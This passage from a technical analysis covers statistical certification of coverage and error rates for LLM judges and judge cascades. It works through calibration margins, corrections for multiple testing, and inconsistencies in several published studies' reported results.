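The mean coverage is 33%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean is below 45% partly because the list is coarse and partly because many runs fail early. Few runs have coverage close to the mean, since about a fifth of label sets certify nothing and the rest average 40%. A team that planned around the mean would expect to review 6,700 of every 10,000 items by hand, but would have a one-in-five chance of having to review all of them.

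### Spreads measured on real judges

Studies of AI judges usually report coverage as an average over many random splits. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) also give some standard deviations. They took 2,000 pairs of answers from each benchmark and randomly split them 1,000 times, using half for calibration and half for testing, with a target error of 10%. Their rule aims to keep error within the target only on average, so it has a much smaller safety margin than a certificate.

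| Judge and benchmark | Coverage: mean (SD) | Measured error: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, MT-Bench | 38.0% (6.4) | 9.8% (2.3) |
| Skywork-Critic, Chatbot Arena | 39.5% (5.0) | 9.8% (2.1) |
| Skywork-Critic, RewardBench | 99.6% (0.8) | 9.4% (0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.9% (4.9) | 9.5% (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JudgeBench | 2.3% (4.1) | 5.2% (8.6) |

Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare answers, agrees with the labels on 90.4% of RewardBench pairs, so it can accept nearly all of them and its coverage has little room to vary. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, it has to abstain on most pairs, and its coverage can easily differ by ten points between two splits of the same data.

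Sampling noise is enough to explain the spread in error on MT-Bench. The judge accepts about 380 pairs in each half, and the observed error on 380 pairs has a standard deviation of about 1.54 points. The rule brings the error in the calibration half close to 10%. The difference between that error and the error in the test half includes the noise of both halves, so its standard deviation is 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2 points, close to the 2.3 that Badshah and colleagues measured.

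With a mean of 9.8% and this much spread, the measured error probably exceeded 10% in almost half of the splits. For the error to stay within the target in 90% of splits, the mean would have to be 1.28 standard deviations below 10%, or about 7%.

In the JudgeBench row, mean coverage is a poor guide to the coverage of any single split. JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, and Qwen2.5-7B picks the right answer on only 58% of its pairs. Coverage can't be negative, so a mean of 2.3% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points implies that many splits had almost no coverage and a few had much more. For example, the judge would produce these figures if it abstained on every pair in 76% of splits and accepted 9.6% of pairs in the rest. Badshah and colleagues do not report the actual share. Splits without verdicts may also explain the low average error, since counting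 them as having zero error would lower the average.

Badshah and colleagues say results vary much less on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, than on JudgeBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is true of the error, but coverage varies slightly more on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### What the guarantee success rate measures

An average can't show whether a calibration-conditional guarantee holds, so Jung and colleagues report the guarantee success rate. Here, this is the share of 1,000 random splits in which agreement on the accepted test items is at least 1 − α. At δ = 0.10 the rate should be about 90% or more, and for their cascades it is slightly above 90%.

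The success rate is a better check than the average error, but it uses the error measured on a finite test set, while the guarantee concerns the true error. With 500 accepted test items, a threshold with a true error of 9% would appear to miss a 10% target about a fifth of the time, and one with a true error of 11% would appear to meet it nearly a quarter of the time. For the invented judge and the five thresholds above, the true error never exceeds the target, but the success rate measured with 1,000 test items would be only about 95%.

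In that figure, runs without any verdicts count as successes, as they do in the theory. It would be 93% if those runs were left out and 76% if they counted as failures. The choice matters most for weak judges and small label sets, where such runs are common. One of Jung and colleagues' baselines is a single small judge, Mistral-7B, with a threshold chosen without a margin. Its coverage and success rate on chatbot conversations are both 0.0%, which suggests that Jung and colleagues counted runs without verdicts as failures there.

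Random splits of one dataset are also not independent samples from the wider population. If the dataset happens to be easier than the items the judge will see later, all 1,000 splits share that advantage. With 1,000 splits, the random error in a success rate of 90% is about one point, but this applies only to the success rate on that dataset, not in the population it came from. The 2021 tutorial on conformal prediction recommends new calibration and test data for every trial, and offers random splits as a substitute because real datasets are finite. Vovk also warns that his eight reshuffled training sets are "not completely independent".

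The splits also understate how much coverage varies when the calibration set is a large share of the dataset. In *SCOPE*, each calibration set contains half of the 2,000 available pairs, so any two sets share about 500 pairs. This overlap halves the variance, according to the standard correction for sampling from a finite pool. If Badshah and colleagues had drawn 1,000 new pairs from the same source each time, the standard deviation of coverage for Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench would have been about 9 points instead of 6.4. The correction is small for Jung and colleagues, who drew 500 labels from 5,200 chatbot comparisons.

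A higher success rate is not necessarily better, because a judge that always abstains has a 100% success rate if runs without verdicts count as successes. Fixed-order testing is valid for any confidence score, so a better score should increase coverage at the same success rate. Jin and colleagues instead present higher success rates, with competitive coverage, as an advantage of their trained confidence score.

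### A judge with one small label set

Most teams can't redraw their labels a thousand times. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives a practical example of a single small set. The paper comes from Squoosh, which sells the kind of judge the paper tests, and it acknowledges this conflict of interest. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looks at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicts which one won a real A/B test, which showed each version to a random share of visitors.

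The labels here are test outcomes instead of human preferences, but they are just as scarce. Only about 150 of the main benchmark's 330 tests had a statistically significant winner.

The judge votes 16 to 20 times on each test, seeing the images in both orders. Its confidence is the difference between the two versions' vote counts, divided by the total number of votes. Because the new version won 76% of the tests in the catalog, a judge could score well by always choosing it. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows the results on tests with a significant winner, but the coverage figures are for all tests.

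| Minimum vote margin | Coverage | κ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

At a margin of 0.6, the data are consistent with a judge that is barely better than chance and with one that is moderately good. This is the only one of the four thresholds whose interval excludes zero, and Dooskin notes that choosing it after seeing the results may have made its result look better than it is.

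The intervals come from resampling the whole set of tests 10,000 times and reapplying the vote threshold each time, so they include the variation in how many tests the judge decides. Resampling only the tests it originally decided would make the intervals too narrow. A team with one calibration set could resample that set and repeat the entire threshold search each time to estimate roughly how much its coverage might have varied. This would not add to the guarantee.

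Dooskin then ran a confirmation on 109 tests not used in calibration. The rule, fixed in advance, was that the judge would decide only when its votes were unanimous. In the earlier data, unanimous verdicts had a κ of 0.349 at 27.8% coverage. In the new data, coverage was almost the same at 30.3%, but κ was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0. The judge was right on 25 of its 33 verdicts (75.8%), while always choosing the new version would have been right on 31 of them.

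The result was inconclusive under the rule set beforehand, which required about 140 verdicts for confirmation. An exact binomial bound gives a similar result. With 8 errors in 33 verdicts and δ = 0.10, the upper bound on the error rate is about 36%.

Coverage stayed steady because the threshold was fixed and counting unanimous votes requires no labels. A threshold certified on labels would have varied with the label set.

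More votes from the same judge would not have made up for the missing labels. On the 31 tests where an earlier run had also been unanimous, the judge gave the same verdict every time. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes carries about as much information as two independent votes.

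## How a cascade of judges divides a small label set

A team that uses a cascade usually has only one set of labels, which its judges must share. Jung and colleagues describe in an appendix how to share it. Jin and colleagues used the same cascade framework in 2026 with their own confidence score. For M judges, the algorithm in the appendix runs as follows.

1. Run the single-judge search for the first, cheapest judge on all the labels, with failure probability δ/M instead of δ.
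2. Remove the calibration items that this judge accepts at its certified threshold.
3. Run the search for the next judge on the remaining items, again with δ/M, and continue down the cascade.

A judge that certifies no threshold accepts nothing, and all its labels go to the next judge.

The guarantee for the whole cascade takes two steps. Let wᵢ be the share of the cascade's verdicts that come from judge i, and Rᵢ the error rate among them. The cascade's error is then

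R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_M R_M.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed α unless at least one judge's error does. The other step is the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to at most the sum of their chances. With three judges and δ = 0.10, each certificate fails with probability at most 0.033, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.10. The union bound itself is only slightly conservative, because even if the three failures were independent, the failure probability allowed for each certificate would rise only to 0.0345.

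### Testing later judges on labels already used

The proof has a gap because the first judge's threshold, which decides which items reach the second judge, was chosen using the same labels. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in filters that use two thresholds. It chooses the first threshold from 50 candidates and divides the second test's failure probability by 50, so that the second guarantee holds whichever candidate is chosen. For a cascade of two judges with α = δ = 0.10, this correction would raise the minimum number of error-free labels for the second judge from 29 to 66.

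Such a large correction is probably unnecessary here. The first search moves from strict to loose thresholds and stops at the first failure, so it never uses labels below the threshold that failed. The two searches share only the labels between that threshold and the last one that passed, which are few if the thresholds are closely spaced. These labels include errors by the first judge, since those errors made the test fail. If the second judge tends to err on the same items, it will look slightly worse than it is, so the bias is conservative.

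### What the division costs

Dividing δ among the judges widens each judge's safety margin. With three judges, the margin grows from 1.28 to 1.83 standard deviations, which has about the same effect as halving the number of labels. By the normal approximation, the invented judge with error 0.02 + 0.12c certifies 45% coverage from 500 labels on its own. Even with all 500 labels, it certifies only about 36% at δ/2 and 28% at δ/3. At δ/4 the equation has no solution, so a typical run certifies nothing.

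The smaller δ also makes a search more likely to stop early. At a 10% target, a judge needs 33 error-free labels at δ/3, compared with 22 at δ. If its search loosens the threshold one item at a time, any error among its 50 most confident items ends the search, compared with 37 for a judge working alone.

Later judges also receive fewer labels and harder items, because they see only the items that earlier judges were unsure about. People tend to disagree about such items too. Jung and colleagues ran a cascade on chatbot conversations with a target agreement of 90% and collected three to five annotations per item. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on items where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82% on items where it abstained.

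Finally, the algorithm requires every judge to meet the target, although the user needs only the total to meet it. Suppose three judges make 28%, 28% and 44% of the verdicts, with true error rates of 4%, 8% and 14%. The cascade's error is 9.5%, within a 10% target, but the last judge's threshold is too loose to certify because that judge's own error exceeds 10%. More labels would not change this, so the lost coverage is separate from the loss caused by small samples. In return, if every judge meets the target, the cascade will too, even if a larger share of future items reaches the last judge. Without that requirement, the total in this example would exceed 10% if the last judge's share rose above 50% and the other two shares fell equally.

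### The allowance for each judge

Jung and colleagues' experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries, gives an idea of how large these losses are. The experiment used 500 labels, three judges and α = δ = 0.10. The cascade gave verdicts on 55.7% of items, and 28.3% of those verdicts came from Mistral-7B, 28.2% from GPT-3.5-turbo and 43.5% from GPT-4-turbo. Applying these shares to the calibration set gives the following counts.

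| Judge | Labels received | Labels accepted | Errors allowed at δ = 0.10 | Errors allowed at δ/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 79 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 421 | 79 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 342 | 121 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | – | 279 | 15 | 9 |

A single certificate for all 279 labels would allow 21 errors (20 for 278 labels). The cascade allows only 9, an observed error rate of 3.2% against a target of 10%. About half of the difference comes from testing three small groups, each of which needs its own margin, and half from dividing δ.

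δ can be divided unequally, as long as the split is fixed in advance and the parts add up to δ. Giving the first two judges 0.02 each and GPT-4-turbo 0.06 would allow 2, 2 and 6 errors, one more in total than the equal split. The gain is small because the labels are still divided into three groups.

These counts are calculated from average shares over 1,000 random splits, so individual runs may differ. Mistral-7B's average of 79 accepted labels could come from some runs in which it accepts 150 and others in which it accepts none.

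The counts describe the algorithm as written, but the published results do not fit it well. For chatbot conversations, where the target error was 15%, the same arithmetic allows about 26 errors on 316 accepted labels, or 8%. Agreement on new items should then average around 92%, but Jung and colleagues measured 85.8%. Their thresholds seem to have been looser than this algorithm would usually choose, and it is unclear why.

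### When another judge raises coverage

A cascade can still cover more than any one of its judges, because each judge may be confident about items that the others are not. For the invented judge, dividing δ by three lowers coverage by 17 points. The two additional judges would together have to add at least 17 points for the cascade to match the single judge's coverage.

On chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues' certified cascade covered 63.2% of items. GPT-4 alone covered 60.9%, even though its threshold had no safety margin and met the target in only 54% of splits. On TL;DR, GPT-4 alone covered 57.7%, again without a margin, and the cascade covered 55.7%. GPT-4 would have covered less in both cases if its threshold had been certified.

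However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of adding judges. The first judge in a cascade sees every item, just as it would alone, and its certified threshold cannot be looser than one chosen without a margin from the same scores and labels. Yet Mistral-7B alone covered 5.6% of TL;DR without a margin, while in the certified cascade it decided nearly 16% of all items. The two setups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the confidence score. If the confidence score did differ, that may also explain part of the cascade's advantage over GPT-4 alone.

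### One certificate for all the errors

The alternative is to pool the errors and certify the thresholds together. Badshah and colleagues do this for a judge that first checks an answer from memory and, if unsure, searches the web and tries again. For a pair of thresholds (t₁, t₂), they count the verdicts accepted at either step and the errors among them, then compute one exact binomial bound at the full δ. The coin-toss model still applies because, once the thresholds are fixed, the confidence scores alone determine which verdict, if any, the judge gives. One step can then have an error rate above α if the other's is below α, and the two steps share a single margin.

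The bound holds for a pair fixed in advance, but their search picks the best of up to a million pairs when there are 1,000 calibration items. Their conservative variant corrects for this by dividing the δ of 0.05 by a million (a Bonferroni correction), which leaves each test a failure probability of 0.00000005. At a 10% target, this raises the minimum number of error-free labels from 29 to 160 and makes the margin as wide as if the team had about a tenth of its labels. The table shows average coverage without and with the correction, for Qwen3-8B as judge on four sets of factual questions.

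| Target error | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 87% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% | 24% → 0% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 82% → 5% | 74% → 30% |
| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 96% → 72% |

At a 10% target, the correction removes almost all coverage on TriviaQA and PopQA, so Badshah and colleagues' description of it as "nearly free" on these datasets holds only at looser targets. On TriviaQA at 10%, the same judge without web search, which needs only one threshold, covered 28%. Adding web search as a second step, with the full correction, would therefore reduce coverage. At 15%, the two-step judge with the correction covered more than the single-threshold judge, 64% compared with 47%.

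They use the uncorrected search for their main results because the measured error stayed within the target on average. An average within the target does not show that 95% of calibration sets would give a valid pair. On TriviaQA at a 15% target, the mean error was about 14%, with a reported spread across splits of 1 to 2 points, so more than 5% of splits probably had a measured error above 15%. Some of that spread is noise in the test data, so the results neither confirm nor refute the guarantee for the chosen pair.

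Uncorrected threshold searches have also contributed to missed accuracy targets in database filtering. Marchant and colleagues tested systems that filter records by a condition written in plain language, using a cheap model for clear cases and a stronger one for the rest. With a 95% accuracy target and δ = 0.05, one system, LOTUS, missed its target significantly more often than δ allowed on 38 of 42 benchmarks. The causes they list include testing grids of thresholds without correction and using approximations that break down when matching records are rare. The exact binomial bound avoids those approximations, so judges calibrated with it could miss their targets much less often.

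### Searching jointly at a lower price

A joint search can be valid without dividing δ by the number of pairs. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) arranges the pairs into tracks. Each track fixes the first threshold and loosens the second step by step, stopping at the first failure. The argument about the first bad threshold then applies within each track, so the search can certify a bad pair only if it certifies that track's first bad pair. The method therefore divides δ only by the number of tracks, and it can choose any pair it has certified.

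He et al. use up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second, or 2,048 pairs. With δ = 0.05, each test has a significance level of 0.0016 instead of 0.000024. For an exact binomial test with a 10% target, this lowers the minimum number of labels needed to pass with no errors from 101 to 62. They set the grid from the confidence scores before drawing any labels, as the proof requires. Their system uses a different test and takes its labels from GPT-5.5 instead of people, but the argument about tracks doesn't depend on either choice.

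Another approach divides the labels instead of the failure probability δ. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses one part of the data to choose and order promising settings, then tests them in that order on the other part. Since the order does not depend on the test labels, every test can use the full δ.

The next table shows these methods applied to the TL;DR cascade, with 500 labels, α = δ = 0.10 and the same 55.7% coverage. The tracks row assumes four candidate thresholds for each of the first two judges, which gives 16 tracks along the third judge's threshold.

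| Method | Failure probability per test | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge certified separately | 0.033 | 9 of 279 (3.2%) |
| Pooled errors, thresholds fixed in advance | 0.10 | 21 of 279 (7.5%) |
| Pooled errors, 16 tracks | 0.006 | 15 of 279 (5.4%) |
| Pooled errors, half the labels used to choose the order | 0.10 | 8 of 139 (5.8%) |
| Pooled errors, Bonferroni over 500 values per judge | 0.0000000008 | 2 of 279 (0.7%) |

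Both the tracks and the split allow a much higher observed error rate than separate certificates do. Some of that gain may disappear in practice, because four candidate thresholds per judge may miss the best combination, and an order chosen from 250 labels may place a bad setting early, which would stop the search.

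## Coverage reported in studies of judge cascades

Most published coverage figures for certified cascades come from Jung and colleagues and from two 2026 papers that build on their method with newer judges. All three studies report averages over 1,000 random splits of labeled datasets. The coverage looks encouraging, but several of the agreement and success rates reported with it are inconsistent with the certification method the papers describe. A team with the same number of labels may therefore get much less coverage than reported.

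### Coverage with 500 labels

Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo at δ = 0.10. They used 500 labels for TL;DR, 500 for Chatbot Arena and 392 for Auto-J. Chatbot Arena is a collection of chatbot conversations in which users compared two replies, and Auto-J is a smaller benchmark that also allows ties.

The guarantee success rate was 90.8% on TL;DR at a 90% target, 91.0% on Chatbot Arena at 85% and 90.2% on Auto-J at 80%. Jung and colleagues also give coverage at other targets in the version they submitted to the ICLR conference.

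| Target agreement | TL;DR | Chatbot Arena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | – | – | 87.4% |
| 65% | – | – | 74.5% |
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% | 60.8% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 42.6% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% | – |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% | – |
| 95% | 28.9% | – | – |

Auto-J is the hardest of the three. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 63.2% of Auto-J's items. Jung and colleagues think the ties may explain the low agreement.

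All three judges are more than two years old, and a current judge would probably cover more at the same targets. But the safety margin for a given number of accepted labels would be the same, so these results are still useful for checking the effect of a small label set.

Better judges raised coverage more than extra prompting did. On Chatbot Arena at an 80% target, the usual three judges covered 77.6% of items, while a cascade that replaced GPT-4-turbo with the open model Mixtral-8×7B covered 68.3%. The usual cascade cost 21.5% as much as sending every item to GPT-4, and the cascade with Mixtral cost 12.6% as much. At an 85% target, raising the number of simulated annotators from one to five increased coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost. If people review every item the judges abstain on, that increase saves 230 reviews per 10,000 items.

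### Calibrating on one group of models and testing on another

To test the effect of distribution shift, Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test items. The table compares this split with the ordinary random splits.

| Target agreement | Coverage, ordinary splits | Coverage, separate chatbots | Success rate, separate chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
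| 75% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The paper describes the loss of coverage as small, but it grows from 7 to 9 percentage points at the first three targets to 16 at the 90% target, which is a third of the coverage. Some of the loss may come from the items rather than the shift. The experiment must leave out conversations that compare a chatbot from one group with a chatbot from the other, because they fit neither set, and the remaining pairs may be harder to judge.

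The success rates are reassuring only for shifts of this kind, where random division made the test chatbots about as likely to be easier to judge as harder. In practice, newer models may be mostly harder or mostly easier to judge than existing ones. For example, if newer models' answers are closer in quality to one another, the judge's error rate could rise at every confidence level.

### Why the tables don't show what certification costs

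On TL;DR, GPT-4-turbo alone, without a safety margin, covered only two percentage points more than the certified cascade, and it met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On Auto-J, coverage was 42.9% and 42.6%, respectively. These comparisons alone don't establish that certification reduces coverage by at most two points.

But the baseline uses one judge, while the cascade uses three. The two extra judges may add coverage that certification then removes, and the tables show only the net result. Measuring the coverage lost to certification would require running the same cascade on the same splits with and without the margin, or varying the number of labels, and Jung and colleagues report neither experiment.

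On Chatbot Arena and Auto-J, as on TL;DR, Mistral-7B decided more items in the certified cascade than it did alone without a margin, which should not happen if the scores and labels are the same. On Chatbot Arena, it decided 15% of all items in the cascade and 0.0% alone. On Auto-J, it decided 21% in the cascade and 12.1% alone.

Another baseline accepts GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its stated confidence is at least the target agreement. On Chatbot Arena, this covered 95.2% of items but met the 85% target in only 0.1% of splits, as expected from an overconfident judge. On TL;DR, it reportedly covered 89.6% of items and met the 90% target in 42% of splits. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4-turbo's best overall agreement on TL;DR is 78.8%. Even if its verdicts were wrong on every item where it abstained, agreement on the rest would be at most 78.8/89.6, or 87.9%, which is below the 90% target.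 The two analyses may have used different parts of TL;DR.

### The margin that 500 labels require

The cascade's mean agreement, a more direct test, was 85.8% on Chatbot Arena. That is only 0.8 points above the target, but the algorithm as described should give a margin several times larger. A figure in the submitted version shows 86.2% for what appears to be the same setting.

At 63.2% coverage, the exact binomial bound at δ/3 sets the following limits for each judge.

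| Judge | Share of verdicts | Labels accepted | Errors allowed | Allowed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.7% | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.8% | 186 | 18 | 9.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.5% | 55 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Total | 100% | 316 | 26 | 8.2% |

The cascade therefore needs about 91.8% agreement on its accepted calibration items to be certified, a margin of 6.8 points.

Agreement on new items should be close to that. A search can stop at a threshold that passed by luck, which makes the calibration result look too good, but bad luck can also stop it early. For the invented judge with five possible thresholds, these effects cancel out. Among label sets that certify at least one threshold, its true error averages 6.8%, the same as the average error rate that the tests allow.

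The shares are averages and vary between runs. Pooling all 316 labels under one certificate at the full δ removes this problem and gives the smallest margin for that coverage. The certificate would allow 38 errors (12.0%), so it would require 88.0% agreement. The other two datasets show the same pattern.

| Dataset | Target | Mean agreement measured | Needed with one pooled certificate | Needed with three certificates |
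|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 85.8% or 86.2% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| TL;DR | 90% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

An even more generous calculation assumes that a single judge accepts all 500 labeled items. At a 15% target error and δ = 0.10, the exact bound would then allow 64 errors, or 12.8%. The allowed rate is essentially no higher with fewer labels or a smaller δ, so any run on Chatbot Arena that certifies a threshold must have at least about 87% agreement on its accepted calibration items. In the submitted version, agreement on test items ranged from 84.3% to 87.3% across the 1,000 runs.

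That range is also surprisingly narrow. In 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are typically about 6.5 standard deviations apart, so a range of 3 points suggests a standard deviation of about half a point. For the invented judge with 500 labels, the true error at certified thresholds has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If results vary by only half a point, a margin of 0.8 points is enough to meet the target more than nine times in ten, so the high success rate and the small margin are consistent with each other. But such a small variation doesn't fit with so few labels. Even with one pooled certificate, a margin of 0.8 points would be typical of a calibration set about ten times as large.

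At the 95% target on TL;DR, a judge calibrated with δ/3 needs 67 accepted labels without an error to certify any threshold. The coverage of 28.9% corresponds to about 145 labels, which is enough for at most two judges. Yet all three contributed on average, with about 73 labels for Mistral-7B, 35 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 37 for GPT-4-turbo. Because the last two averages are below 67, those judges must have certified nothing in many runs and much more in others.

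Jung and colleagues do not explain the small margins. The experiments may have used a different search, a different bound or more labels than the paper describes. The two averages for Chatbot Arena also suggest that the table and the figure came from different runs. Only the code behind the experiments could confirm the cause of the small margins.

The submitted version reports both agreement and coverage at each target, so anyone planning to use the method can see how much coverage they would lose by requiring higher agreement. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade covers 79.1% of items at 81.7% agreement, 63.2% at 86.2% and 48.1% at 90.8%, so coverage falls by a little over 3 points for each additional point of agreement. The same curve gives rough estimates for an 85% target with 500 labels.

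| Thresholds | Agreement needed | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 85% | 67% |
| One pooled certificate | 88% | 57% |
| Three certificates, as described | 94% | just under 40% |

The agreement required in the last row is higher than the 91.8% calculated above because lower coverage leaves each judge with fewer labels, which widens the margins again. That row also extrapolates the curve beyond the published points and is the least certain of the three. By this estimate, certification with 500 labels lowers coverage by more than 25 points, although the published comparison suggests almost no loss.

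### Newer judges that miss their targets

Jin and colleagues repeated the protocol with open models in a paper first posted in May 2026 and revised in August. They again used 500 labels, δ = 0.10 and 1,000 splits, with a target of 85% on every dataset. One cascade runs from Llama3-8B through Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B. The other replaces the first two judges with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025, is the newest judge in any of the three studies, so none of them tests certified cascades with judges from 2026.

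The table gives coverage followed by success rate. The first three results columns show the Llama–Qwen cascade with different confidence scores. Predictive probability is the probability the judge assigns to its preferred answer. The trained score comes from a small neural network that Jin and colleagues fitted on about 3,000 additional examples per dataset. HH-RLHF contains pairs of replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

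| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Predictive probability | Trained score | Mistral–Llama cascade, simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8%, 90.2% | 56.2%, 87.1% | 56.4%, 92.7% | 84.8%, 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 34.1%, 90.8% | 37.6%, 86.9% | 38.4%, 94.8% | 52.6%, 72.8% |
| TL;DR | 45.8%, 73.6% | 43.8%, 74.9% | 47.6%, 79.2% | 58.9%, 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0%, 46.9% | 58.6%, 0.0% | 36.9%, 51.6% | 42.5%, 37.0% |

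Jin and colleagues tested 40 combinations of five confidence scores, four datasets and two cascades. Only seven reached the promised 90%. On Chatbot Arena, the Mistral–Llama cascade covered 33 points more than the other cascade but missed the target in about a quarter of splits, so its high coverage can't be compared with coverage that meets the guarantee.

They attribute the failures to confidence that does not rise and fall with agreement. But under fixed-order testing, such confidence reduces coverage without affecting validity. The calibration and test items also come from the same source, because they are random splits of one dataset.

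A valid method should have a success rate of at least roughly 45%. At least 90% of splits should give a threshold with a true agreement of 85% or more. In the worst case, true agreement is exactly 85% in all of these, and test-set noise pushes measured agreement below the target about half the time. On HH-RLHF, eight of the ten success rates are below 45%, and with predictive probability none of the 1,000 splits met the target in either cascade. Poorly ordered confidence alone cannot cause such low rates if the search works as described.

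Part of the 46.9% on HH-RLHF might have a harmless explanation, which is that runs without any verdicts count as failures. This cannot explain the 0.0%, because those runs covered 58.6% of items on average, so some gave verdicts, and all of those must have missed the target. It also cannot fully explain the failures of the Mistral–Llama cascade on Chatbot Arena, where 26% of splits failed but at most 15.2% could have had no verdicts, given the average coverage of 84.8%.

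The paper's measurements of ranking quality give this explanation only limited support. Jin and colleagues take all pairs of items in which the judge agreed with people on one and disagreed on the other, and measure how often the confidence score is higher for the item on which they disagreed. Within each dataset, their trained score has fewer of these errors than the other scores and a higher success rate. The same relationship does not hold across datasets. With simulated annotators, Qwen2.5-72B misordered 36.8% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 39.2% on AlpacaEval. Its ranking was therefore slightly better on HH-RLHF, but the cascade's success rate was 46.9% there and 90.8% on AlpacaEval. The ranking figures are for only one of the cascade's three judges, but they make poor ranking an unlikely explanation for so large a gap.

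An appendix on the experiments gives no other cause. In a simulation described there, adding noise to the confidence score produces more misordered pairs and more places where agreement falls as confidence rises. The simulation leaves out the certification step, so it can't show whether either problem leads to missed targets. Jin and colleagues have published their code, and it would be worth checking whether the search really stops at the first failed test and what a judge does if no threshold passes.

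### Choosing among more than two answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied judges that pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, instead of comparing two, in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. The paper shares two authors with Jin and colleagues' paper, and its argument is similar. With more candidates, the judge has to spread its probability over more answers, and its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether people would agree with its choice.

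Their method has two stages. The first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that, on average, contains the answer people prefer at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks an answer from the shortlist, and the second stage certifies a confidence threshold for that pick with a target error of 10%, using only calibration items whose preferred answer is on the shortlist. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement, with δ = 0.10. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer less often as the judge's confidence rises. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on several judges and datasets but did not prove it.

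Each dataset had about 3,000 items for each number of candidates. Half of these, about 1,500, were used as calibration labels, three times as many as in the other two studies. The table shows coverage and success rate on TL;DR with ten candidates, using the confidence score that worked best.

| Judge or cascade | Without a shortlist | With a shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35%, 63.1% | 45%, 95.1% |
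| Qwen2.5-72B | 50%, 72.6% | 64%, 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56%, 76.4% | 70%, 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5: 7B, 32B, 72B | 60%, 65.7% | 78%, 93.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 63%, 68.3% | 81%, 94.2% |

On the other three datasets, cascades with a shortlist covered 70% to 81% of items, and all met the target in more than 90% of splits.

All the coverage tables are for ten candidates. For 5 and 20 candidates, Li and colleagues mainly report how well confidence tracks agreement, by comparing pairs of thresholds and counting how often the stricter one has lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR without a shortlist, this happened in 14% of pairs with 5 candidates, 24% with 10 and 34% with 20. The success rate fell from 82% with 5 candidates to 50% with 20. With a shortlist, the success rate stayed at 91% or higher.

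The labels are less direct than in the two-answer studies because no person compared all ten candidates. The original datasets contain only comparisons of two answers, so Li and colleagues combined the answers to each query and used other models to write more where there were too few. They treated the answer that people had most often preferred in those comparisons as the best of the ten. To keep the added answers from being better than the preferred one, they gave the models a less preferred answer as an example, but they did not use human labels to check that the added answers were worse.

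As in Jin and colleagues' paper, poorly ordered confidence cannot explain why the method without a shortlist missed its target so often. Li and colleagues' proof for their second stage relies on the same property of fixed-order testing and does not require agreement to rise with confidence. The same argument would guarantee that the method without a shortlist succeeds.

The published pseudocode contains another possible cause, but it does not fit the reported results either. In both methods, the threshold starts at minus infinity and changes only when a test passes. If the first test fails, the judge accepts every item when it should abstain on all of them, which would break the guarantee and lower the success rate. Without abstention, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on only 58% of TL;DR items. Agreement would therefore vary widely across a mixture of such runs and successful ones, but its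 reported standard deviation is 1.5 points.

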